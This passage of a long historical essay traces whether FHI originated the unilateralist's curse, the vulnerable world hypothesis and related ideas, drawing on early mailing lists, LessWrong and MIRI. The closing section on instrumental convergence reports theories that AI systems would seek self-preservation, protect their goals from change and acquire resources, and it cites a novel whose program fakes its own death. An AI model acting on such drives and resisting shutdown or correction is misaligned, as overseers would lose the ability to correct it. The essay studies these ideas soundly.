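In the earlier example, agents are equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions, so the p terms cancel. Requiring only one approval is then better whenever an action chosen at random would be worth taking. If a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, more than half of the possible actions must be good, and if it does ten times as much, about 91% must be. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchy were more plausible for an economy, so they used nearly the same model to argue for letting many people try. A failed business usually costs little compared with what a successful one can bring, whereas a harmful engineered virus could do far more damage than a useful one could do good.

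Armstrong had a similar reservation, although he worked at FHI. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he accepted the argument but thought institutions often deal with the problem already. He thought a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He also thought it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, although many cities could afford to.

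Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His examples include research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, and the introduction of leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to control pollution. This claim is much narrower than the general principle of conformity and easier to defend. It also answers most of the historical objection, since few of history's admired mavericks risked a global disaster.

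### Rational agents and real people

A different criticism is that sensible altruists would not behave as the model assumes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, applies a 1998 analysis by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, whose work economists have tested on juries that must be unanimous. Suppose that three scientists can each publish a risky paper, that publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression knows that the decision matters only if the other two stay silent. If those two are following their own impressions, both impressions must be unfavourable. With two unfavourable impressions and one favourable, there is only a 25% chance that publication would be good, so the scientist should stay silent too.

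But if everyone reasons like this, nobody can infer the others' impressions from their silence, and each scientist has a reason to publish after all. Scientists with favourable impressions should therefore publish only some of the time, with a probability of about 15% each in a group of 15. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper is then about 43%, compared with 99% if they all follow their impressions. A majority vote would reach the wrong decision less than 2% of the time.

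Bostrom and colleagues had already discussed most of this. In their working paper, they give a similar example, in which a green light is right 75% of the time, and conclude that several agents should not always act on it. The post still usefully corrects the common belief that a large enough group of well-meaning people is certain to do something harmful, and it shows that individual rationality is a poor substitute for a vote.

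Experiments suggest that people are not that rational. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. They gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, artificial-intelligence researchers, and lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games for money. In each case, several people shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could force an event to happen. Participants generally forced it too often, because they acted when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious and reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

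*Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation from July 2025, reconstructs one of these games. One of two boxes contains a prize. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, in which case everyone gets box B. Each player receives a private hint that is between 51% and 100% reliable, and decides how reliable a hint in favour of B must be before acting on it. In the curve that Baldava fitted to the experimental results, players with one cent at stake require 76% reliability in a group of three and only 77% in a group of fifty, while the best threshold rises from about 75% to about 97%. People were therefore close to the right level of caution in small groups, but they hardly adjusted for group size.

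### Who took up the name

The name caught on mainly among people who already read FHI's work. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, people on LessWrong mention the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a Substack post, applies it to campaigners for digital minds. Lewis and colleagues brought it into experimental psychology, though one of them worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Baldava's simulation was for a course run by the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for complex-systems research, so the name has spread at least a little further.

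There is little sign that economists who study organisations have adopted the term. They had their own terms for the same formula long before 2012, so they had little reason to borrow a new one. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later article, still compares hierarchies with polyarchies. *Cursed Rationalizability* shows that "cursed" also has a technical meaning in economics, for people who fail to learn from what others' choices imply, but this usage comes from the winner's curse.

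### How much of it needed FHI

The idea that the most optimistic person decides, and is likely to be wrong, did not depend on FHI. Auction theorists had it, and so did Sah and Stiglitz. The exact statement didn't depend on FHI either, since the formula was in print 27 years before the first known use of the name "unilateralist's curse".

The institute did coin the name. It was easy to adapt from "winner's curse", but unlike "polyarchy", it gave people a short way to raise the problem with somebody about to act alone. Without the name, scientists would still have agreed to moratoriums, as they did in 1974, and would have argued about each case separately.

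Without FHI, the principle of conformity is the part most likely to have been missing for a long time. Sah and Stiglitz's work was in leading economics journals from 1985, and no one seems to have turned it into advice for individual altruists before FHI did. That gap of more than 25 years suggests that the chance of someone else doing so was low, perhaps 3% or 4% a year. The chance was probably rising by 2012, because biologists had just spent months arguing over whether to publish the bird flu experiments, so a delay of ten or fifteen years is a more reasonable guess than thirty.

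FHI also has a better claim to this concept than to information hazards. Bostrom wrote it up with Sandberg, and their colleague Armstrong worked on the mathematics. But most of the people who took it up were FHI's own readers, and the experiments suggest that people in large groups, who most need the advice, still don't follow it.

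## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The unilateralist's curse can cause a disaster even when everybody means well. In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom also considered technologies that would give enormous power to people who mean harm. He wrote it when FHI had more money and staff than ever, which gave the institute its best chance to contribute. But much of the argument was already in print, some of it in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks.

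### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wisdom.

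Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. After Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, physicists learned that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery and a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but any inventive student would eventually have worked it out. A government could have closed physics departments and confiscated batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs, and a few of them would have blown up cities. Before physicists did the research, nobody could have known that bombs would be hard to make.

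The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point provide capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
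- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but humanity could recover from it. Bostrom mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, and sets it aside. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable.

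The urn suggests a simple calculation. If each invention has the same chance q of being ruinous, independently of the others, the chance of surviving n inventions is

(1 − q)^n.

If q is one in a thousand, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving 100 inventions, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Any constant risk, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero.

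Bostrom doesn't use this formula, and his hypothesis doesn't depend on it. One black ball would make the world vulnerable, even if every other invention were harmless. The formula doesn't prove the hypothesis either, because q may not be constant. If the risk were 10% in the first century and halved in every century after that, humanity would have an 81% chance of never drawing a black ball. The draws are also unlikely to be independent. Bostrom suggests imagining elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling on one drags others along, and textures that hint at a ball's colour. The formula also ignores how the world is governed, which matters because, Bostrom argues, a technology that would ruin one kind of society might not ruin another.

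### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A Cold War in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
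| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |

Whether a weapon creates a type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions in a year, civilization would probably not last long, because only one group would have to succeed.

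The Cold War came closer to type 2a. Each superpower could hide missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to destroy the other's arsenal in a surprise attack. Bostrom points out that if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had good reason to attack first.

Type 0 covers honest mistakes. In 1954, American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Luckily, the physicists who had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere were right. If they had instead found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to rule it out, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would count that as type 2a, because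 the cause would be rivalry and not just a miscalculation.

### Policing and global governance

People could make a vulnerable world safe by restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively or governing the world as a whole. Bostrom thinks the first two would help only a little. Stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition, since humanity would stagnate permanently. Slowing down particular dangerous technologies makes more sense, but it only delays the danger if no defence is possible.

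Bostrom's case against relying on better motives is partly mathematical. Nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to devastate civilization with a future technology. It might be one or it might be thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people reduces that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten. It therefore prevents disaster in about 10% of cases if the possibilities cover three powers of ten, and in about 5% if they cover six. Bostrom gives the same figures without showing the calculation. Greater altruism would also do little about type 2b vulnerabilities. He guesses that half the world's population might accept a harmful technology that saved each of them less than 1% of their income. Doubling the necessary bribe from 1% to 2% would avert disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures.

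That leaves policing and governance. To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and "freedom officers" can send a drone or the police. He intends the names to sound Orwellian. If the tags cost $140 per person per year, he estimates, the world could have them for less than 1% of its GDP. (With 7.7 billion people the bill is about $1.1 trillion, which in 2019 was less than 1% of world GDP after adjusting for local prices, but about 1.2% at market exchange rates.)

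Policing alone would not stop states from attacking each other, and a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else. Bostrom concludes that only effective global governance combined with intensive policing would protect the world against most vulnerabilities. Governments might also have to prepare before they knew of any specific threat, because only days or hours might pass between a discovery and its misuse. They could build a surveillance system and leave it mostly switched off, though Bostrom admits this would make oppression easier.

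Bostrom says that all this is one reason for such measures, but does not settle whether they are desirable overall. He says almost nothing about their disadvantages because, in his view, most people already know them.

### Earlier warnings

People have linked dangerous technology to world government since the invention of the atomic bomb. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a speech that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945. Russell imagined St Paul's and the British Museum in rubble, and said that the world had to abolish war, not just make it rare. In Bostrom's terms, Russell was describing a type-2a vulnerability and proposing to leave the default condition. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

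In 1961 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that technological civilizations might be hard to find because they last only a few thousand years before they destroy themselves or decline. In his 1998 essay on the "Great Filter", Hanson asked which step between lifeless planets and visible space-faring civilizations is so improbable that it almost never happens. If humanity has not yet reached that step, the outlook is bad. Bostrom used this argument in 2002 and wrote that perhaps almost every civilization causes its own extinction when it reaches a certain level of technology. This is close to the strong version of his later hypothesis, but without the exception for better-governed civilizations.

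By 2000, technologists were more worried about individuals than about states. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and was glad that Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who had killed three people with home-made bombs, was not a molecular biologist. Joy's concept is the same as Bostrom's type 1, but Joy wanted to give up the most dangerous lines of research, whereas Bostrom wanted to make it safe to continue. In 2003, Rees's survey of the dangers of the century also warned that one person might soon be able to kill millions.

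Yudkowsky turned the same worry into a joke, Moore's law of mad science, named after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. In the wording of *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, a futurist's blog post, the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. It is unclear when he first made the remark, but people were discussing it online by October 2015. Taken literally, it means the threshold would fall from 160 to 140 in 30 years. Assuming the usual bell curve and a world population of eight billion, the number of people above the threshold would rise from about 250,000 to about 30 million. The joke implies a steady trend, however, while one unlucky discovery could make Bostrom's hypothesis true.

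Bostrom's own 2002 paper was the most complete forerunner. Drawing heavily on the engineer Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology, Bostrom argued that microscopic self-replicating robots would probably be easier to build than a defence against them. The world would then go through a "period of vulnerability", in which rogue states or lone psychopaths would sooner or later release the robots unless governments controlled the technology, if necessary by attacking a country that refused to cooperate. He also recommended developing better surveillance, and wrote that a ban would be hard to enforce in a world with "lots of autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance". Those two obstacles are the first two parts of the semi-anarchic default condition, which he named 17 years later. The 2002 paper also mentions strange matter, and arms races in which each side has an incentive to strike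 first. It discusses global warming, but as a runaway physical process rather than a problem of incentives.

In 2017, a year before Bostrom's working paper, John Sotos posted a mathematical version of the same worry in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. If E people are able to end civilization, and each has a chance P of doing so in any given year, civilization should last about 1/(E × P) years. For example, if a million people each had a one in 100 million chance, it would last about a century. Sotos used the growth of medical publications to estimate how many people might acquire the skills. He predicted a median survival time of decades to centuries, and offered this as an explanation for why we haven't detected other civilizations. His model is more exact about type 1 than Bostrom's paper is, but it doesn't cover the other types.

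### Persson and Savulescu

The closest philosophical parallel came from FHI's neighbours. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started from the claim that doing great harm is easier than doing great good. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few people ever get the chance to save as many lives at once. Science increases the harm one person can do, and drugs or genetic changes that made people cleverer would speed up science and enable more people to misuse it. Since a tiny immoral minority could cause a catastrophe, Persson and Savulescu concluded that making people more altruistic and fair-minded, by biological means if possible, was more urgent than making them cleverer. They later wrote that a few states had acquired the power to destroy the world in the twentieth century, and that perhaps millions of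 people would acquire it in the twenty-first.

In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, they argued that liberal democracies were badly equipped for this. To guard against terrorists with modern weapons, such societies might have to watch their citizens more closely. To deal with climate change, they would need voters who cared more about foreigners and future generations. These two problems correspond to Bostrom's types 1 and 2b.

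Persson and Savulescu mainly wanted to change the third part of the default condition, people's motives, while Bostrom wanted to change the other two. His calculation about halving the number of malicious people is a strong objection to their remedy, at least as a defence against terrorism. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, report John Harris's separate objection that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay research that saves lives. They add that it would also delay the science needed for moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu had accepted would take a lot more research.

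The two arguments were not independent. Savulescu directed Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices with FHI. Bostrom had learned of Martin's plans from him, and the two edited a collection together, with *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008) as its introduction. Bostrom thanks Savulescu in the 2019 paper, but cites *Unfit for the Future* only once, in a note on whether slightly kinder people might cooperate better. Influence could easily have gone in both directions, since Bostrom's 2002 paper had been public for six years when Persson and Savulescu published theirs.

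However, Savulescu had his own post and centre, and Persson worked mainly in Sweden. They would probably have made their argument even if FHI had never opened. It is harder to know whether they would have made it if Bostrom had never written about existential risk.

### Surveillance, evidence and defence

Most of the public argument has been about the freedom tags. One reader of the working paper admired it but wanted Bostrom to reconsider that passage before publication, even though it was clearly an extreme hypothetical, and Bostrom kept it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Progress Forum, calls the paper influential and presents Bostrom as arguing for greater powers of this kind, although he had declined to give an overall judgment.

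Critics of surveillance have good reason to worry. A world government that could watch everybody could stay in power indefinitely, and oppression might drive more people into the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom replies that a system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it, and that one built calmly might be less dangerous than one built in a panic after an attack. Both replies are reasonable, but they assume that whoever controls the system will respect its safeguards for a very long time.

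Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes the problem worse. Humanity could recover from the death of 15% of its population, but perhaps not from a world government that used advanced surveillance to prevent progress permanently, which Bostrom had listed as an existential disaster in 2002. Anyone who follows his rule of putting existential risk first should therefore accept the Panopticon only if it would prevent more permanent disasters than it caused. To show that it would, Bostrom would need the stronger version of the hypothesis that he set aside.

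A second objection is that nobody has ever drawn a black ball. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, but how much depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% probability that the urn is harmless and a 50% probability that it is dangerous, with each ball having a one in a thousand chance of being black. After 1,000 safe draws, the probability that the urn is dangerous falls to 27%. The true figure may be higher, because future inventions will probably be more powerful than past ones. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since its supporters can always say that the black ball is still to come.

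The urn also makes invention look more like blind luck than it is. In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so they might evade immune systems. Nobody had made such an organism, and the scientists recommended against making one without strong evidence that it would be safe. If they are right, they recognised a black ball while it was still in the urn. This supports Bostrom's own suggestion that people can sometimes get clues in advance, though one example doesn't show that researchers will always notice in time.

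Technology also provides defences, such as vaccines and disease monitoring. Bostrom wanted protective technologies to arrive first, and allowed that a vulnerability can close when a good enough defence becomes available. The risk depends on how long that takes. If there is a 10% chance of a devastating attack each year, civilization has a 19% chance of suffering at least one if the defence takes two years and a 96% chance if it takes thirty, so only the longer delay would make devastation "extremely likely".

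Two of Bostrom's colleagues, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, found a reason for some optimism in 2019. They modelled conflicts and showed that when both sides invest more over time, attackers can gain the advantage at first and defenders later. For example, with good enough tools for finding software flaws, defenders may eventually repair nearly all of them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for favouring defensive technology, partly because it would reduce the need for a powerful central authority. Defensive technology would not help against a weapon that has no defence, which is the case that worries Bostrom most.

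Specific defences are easier to test than the hypothesis as a whole. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies should make synthetic DNA, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested the software that DNA companies use to screen orders and found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some of the programs missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. That would greatly reduce an ordinary risk, but missing 3% might still be too dangerous if a single success could kill billions.

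### Credit for the hypothesis

The hypothesis reached the public quickly. In April 2019 Bostrom discussed it at the TED conference, and The Next Web (2019) compared it to a 1998 episode of *The Outer Limits* in which a student builds a cold-fusion bomb. Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe wrote a popular version for the magazine *Aeon* in 2021. By March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Vulnerable world hypothesis* noted that people cite it in discussions about the safety of advanced technologies. The physicist Michael Nielsen applied similar reasoning to AI in 2025, arguing that even a system that did exactly what its users wanted would be dangerous if it helped them discover "recipes for ruin".

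The underlying idea did not depend on FHI. Russell described the part about states in 1945, Joy described the part about individuals in 2000, and Bostrom had most of both by 2002. Bostrom introduced the name and the urn metaphor while he was at the institute. They were probably important in spreading the idea, because "black ball" is easy to remember and his 2002 discussion was scattered through a long paper that covered many other topics.

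The institute's strongest claim to credit is for the exact formulation of the hypothesis. Bostrom thanks 36 people by name, many of them current or former colleagues, and he uses both information hazards and the unilateralist's curse to explain why Szilard's secret would have leaked. Sotos, however, stated the type-1 problem precisely before Bostrom did. Without Bostrom, it might have taken another ten or twenty years for someone to produce a single definition that covers terrorists, nuclear powers and ordinary polluters, and traces all three dangers to gaps in government. If only FHI had been missing, the delay would probably have been shorter, because Bostrom had been working towards such a definition since 2002.

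## Mailing lists, LessWrong and MIRI as other sources of the ideas

Bostrom began working towards these concepts years before he founded the institute. He did some of the work in public, on mailing lists where Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky also wrote. If people on those lists already had the concepts, or would soon have had them, the institute mattered much less to the concepts' origin than its reputation suggests. Much of the correspondence is still online, so readers can check what they wrote and when.

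### What the Extropians had discussed by 2001

The Extropians' mailing list opened in 1991 as a forum for transhumanists, many of them libertarians. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange among the members. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early posts private, but some from 1996 and 1997 are now public. In *A double feature on the Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) describes being constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk the members had already covered in 1996. This does not show that they had defined the debate's central concepts.

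Bostrom himself wrote the list's closest thing to a draft of the 2002 paper on existential risks. In August 1998, another member argued that if the Doomsday Argument was right, nobody could do anything about it. (The argument uses the number of people who have lived so far to infer that extinction may be fairly near.) Bostrom (1998), then at the London School of Economics, replied that people could still reduce each of the actual threats, and listed "black goo", meteors, physics experiments, nuclear and germ warfare, and environmental collapse. He also wanted risks to become much more prominent within transhumanism. His reply covers extinction but not the permanent loss of potential, which he included in the abstract he posted to the list in May 2001. The list gave Bostrom an audience for the concept of existential risk, but there is little sign that any other member proposed a competing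 one.

The list contributed some of the engineering behind astronomical waste. Bradbury (1999) calculated that the Sun produces enough energy in about 50 years to break and remake all the atomic bonds in the rest of the solar system, so a civilization could rebuild its computers every few decades to think about something new. But energy used to build better computers can't be used for thinking now, and Bradbury said he would hate to be responsible for the "present-value analysis". In *ASTROENGINEERING*, Bradbury (2001) told Hanson that astronomers didn't yet have good enough statistics to know that no stars were going dark. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Bradbury's manuscript on star-powered computers. Bradbury noticed a conflict between thinking now and thinking later, but he did not count lost lives or compare delay with extinction.

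Yudkowsky came much closer to the vulnerable world hypothesis. In July 1999, members were discussing what might destroy every civilization before it became visible to others. Yudkowsky (1999) thought the most plausible answer was that every advance in technology had helped attackers more than defenders, while making global destruction cheaper and easier to cause by accident. If the trend continued, "one guy with a basement lab" could eventually blow up the planet. He wrote this the year before Joy's article in *Wired*, and his argument covers both malicious individuals and honest mistakes. But Yudkowsky added that nobody could do anything about it, whereas Bostrom made an exception for better-governed civilizations.

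The same worry about attackers led the list to discuss what to publish. Sixteen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Spike Jones told the list that he had thought of a cheap way for terrorists to do enormous damage. He asked whether posting it would help them or alert the people who could prevent it. Yudkowsky (2001) thought the terrorists had probably had the idea already, but he advised Jones not to post it and to tell one friend with military connections, who could pass it to the right people. If individuals could avoid the danger, for example by leaving a major city, Yudkowsky thought Jones should tell everyone. Yudkowsky also regretted having once posted an easy way to make fusion weapons "for no better reason than to win an argument".

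Yudkowsky gave this advice eight years before Bostrom's draft on information hazards. He didn't name the problem or offer a typology, but his advice is more practical than most of the draft because it includes a rule about whom to tell and when to make an exception.

### A quarrel about bombing AI laboratories

A year earlier, list members had argued about one person acting for everybody. Eugene Leitl wrote that he would use nuclear weapons against individual facilities if they were about to create a sufficiently dangerous AI. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people who had built it. Yudkowsky thought it was natural to believe that nobody else can be trusted, but he also thought this belief leads only to endless infighting.

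Leitl replied that if he was wrong, some researchers would die, but if they were wrong, the dead might include everyone on planets millions of light years away. Yudkowsky (2000) answered that if Leitl could kill people whose technology he distrusted, others could do the same. Supporters of AI could kill nanotechnologists, and anyone who distrusted copying minds into computers could kill the people working on it. He asked whether such a world would handle new technologies better than a nonviolent one.

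Yudkowsky's question resembles the principle of conformity, since both concern what happens if everybody acts on their own judgment. But his argument is about ethics and conflict, and contains no statistics. He did not point out that the most alarmed person on the list would probably be overestimating the danger, or that the problem would grow with the number of people able to attack.

He also applied the caution to only one side. He thought the best available solution for a single engineering decision was to trust the engineer, and he was willing to trust any successful AI team that showed a basic concern for safety. But a team that switches on an AI is also acting for everyone. Suppose that ten teams each have a 16% chance of wrongly believing their design to be safe, as in the earlier model of the curse. If their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will go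 ahead with a dangerous AI.

Hanson (2000) noticed a related inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky now wanted everyone to trust scientists, but a week earlier he had objected to "EarthWeb", an imagined online system in which the public would make decisions through betting markets, because emotional people might make stupid mistakes. Hanson replied that people who recognised that scientists knew better would not bet against them, so scientists would effectively run the market anyway. Such a market pools many people's estimates, and pooling is the most accurate of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues later considered. Together, the members had reached the moral objection to acting alone and one good remedy, but not the formula, which Sah and Stiglitz had published 15 years earlier.

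### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

By the time of this quarrel, Yudkowsky was signing his messages with the address of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute opened in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. Safety became its main concern later, as Yudkowsky grew more worried about the risks. He also ran SL4, a mailing list for people who already took superintelligent machines seriously.

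Bostrom wrote there too. In a 2004 message quoted in Wilson (2004), he told the members he had finished an essay, half-written since 2001, about how evolution could make a civilization more advanced and much worse. Wilson replied that it covered a large part of what he had been trying to say, in much more detail. This looks like a small case of multiple discovery, on a subject Bostrom had already included among his whimpers. But Wilson could have picked up the idea from the 2002 paper, which had been public for over two years.

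The early MIRI was unlikely to produce a general theory of catastrophe. Its staff wanted to build an AI and, increasingly, to learn how to give it the right goals. They had no particular reason to classify kinds of harmful information, from spoilers to state secrets. They needed Bostrom's broader concepts mainly to explain why their own work was important.

### Independence after 2006

FHI opened in 2005, and within a year its ideas were hard to distinguish from the forums'. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that FHI's director, Bostrom, edited with Ćirković. He sent drafts to the mailing lists in June 2006, and forum members in effect reviewed them. Hibbard, who had proposed training an AI partly by reinforcement, complained to four lists at once that Yudkowsky had not shown any general problem with the approach (Hibbard 2006).

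The August draft of Yudkowsky (2006), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, begins by observing that very few people would want to destroy the world. Even ruthless companies and reckless scientists need a world in which to pursue their ambitions, so whoever destroyed it would probably do so by mistake. The unilateralist's curse starts from the same idea. But Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for Bostrom's book, and the two had been talking for years, so it can't show that people on the forums would have reached the idea independently.

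In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, the group blog that FHI had helped to start. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on catastrophic risks in the summer of 2008, and late that year he and Hanson debated on the blog whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. MIRI published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which describes Hanson as an FHI research associate. When LessWrong opened in 2009, its founding texts were largely essays Yudkowsky had written for Overcoming Bias.

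LessWrong's entry *Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, traces the site's focus on existential risks to Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste. Except for Posner's *Catastrophe*, all seven of the entry's references are to works that Bostrom wrote or edited, or to chapters in the 2008 collection. The LessWrong post *Other Existential Risks*, which argues that unsafe AI isn't the only danger, refers readers to FHI's page of lectures from the 2008 conference.

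If FHI had never existed but Bostrom had still been working, the forums would have been a fairly good alternative source of the concepts. Both mailing lists and the Singularity Institute existed before FHI, and Hanson and Yudkowsky could have started a blog without Oxford's help. Even so, Bostrom would probably have completed most of the concepts himself. Without him, the forums would have been a much weaker alternative, because his papers had done so much to interest their members in existential risk.

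The archives allow a very rough estimate of the rate at which forum members would publish precise versions of these ideas. Members were discussing the problem behind the unilateralist's curse 12 years before Armstrong's technical report used the name, and the danger at the centre of the vulnerable world hypothesis 19 years before Bostrom's working paper. Adding the eight years for information hazards gives a total of 39 years in which somebody on the forums could have published a precise version of one of these ideas, and nobody seems to have done so. At a constant rate of 2.5% a year for each idea, the chance that nobody would publish in that time is 38%. At 8% a year, it is only 4%. These figures suggest a rate of a few per cent a year, much like the rate for an ordinary scientific paper.

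That estimate is probably too low. It covers only concepts that people credit to FHI, so it leaves out any that forum members completed first. It also assumes that members had no reason to wait, although some knew Bostrom and could reasonably have left the philosophy papers to him. A fairer test would include ideas that came from the same circle but did not originate at FHI.

### Different goals, similar means

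One such idea, now called instrumental convergence, is that the same steps would help machines achieve very different goals. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach are both more likely to succeed if they stay switched on, keep their present goals and acquire more energy and computers. This implies that a machine could be dangerous to people without disliking them, because they were using something it needed.

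Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) already has a program that spreads through computer networks, tries to survive and gather resources, and fakes its own death. A standard AI textbook credits Minsky with a non-fiction version, in which a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, uses up the Earth to build supercomputers.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) considered how an artificial mind might differ from a human one and which differences its designers could control. He had first sent the Extropians an "open commentary" version. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, in an example where a machine converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. The danger is the same, but this was one warning in a very long document about how to build a safe AI.

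The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro devoted a whole paper to it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. He posted the paper in November 2007, and it appeared in a conference volume the following February. His argument was largely economic. Omohundro (2008) expected self-improving systems to come to act roughly like the rational agents of economics, which choose whatever scores highest on a "utility function", a numerical ranking of outcomes. Such a system would have a reason to protect its utility function. For example, a system with the goal of curing disease would use that goal to judge a proposed switch to counting sand, and the switch would rank badly because the system would stop curing disease.

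In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the "instrumental convergence thesis". It holds that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Together, the two theses explain why he thought a highly intelligent machine might have a trivial goal and still compete with people for resources.

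The two lists of aims overlap heavily:

| Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement; better technology |
| Protecting the utility function from change | Goal-content integrity |
| Protecting the system that measures utility | No separate heading |
| Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition |

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people fill in their tax returns for the sake of other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. He also listed reasons why an agent might change its own goals. For example, it might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. He noted too that a program that can copy itself may place little value on the survival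 of any one copy, provided that something with the same goal continues. These points refined Omohundro's argument, which had already allowed for exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions.

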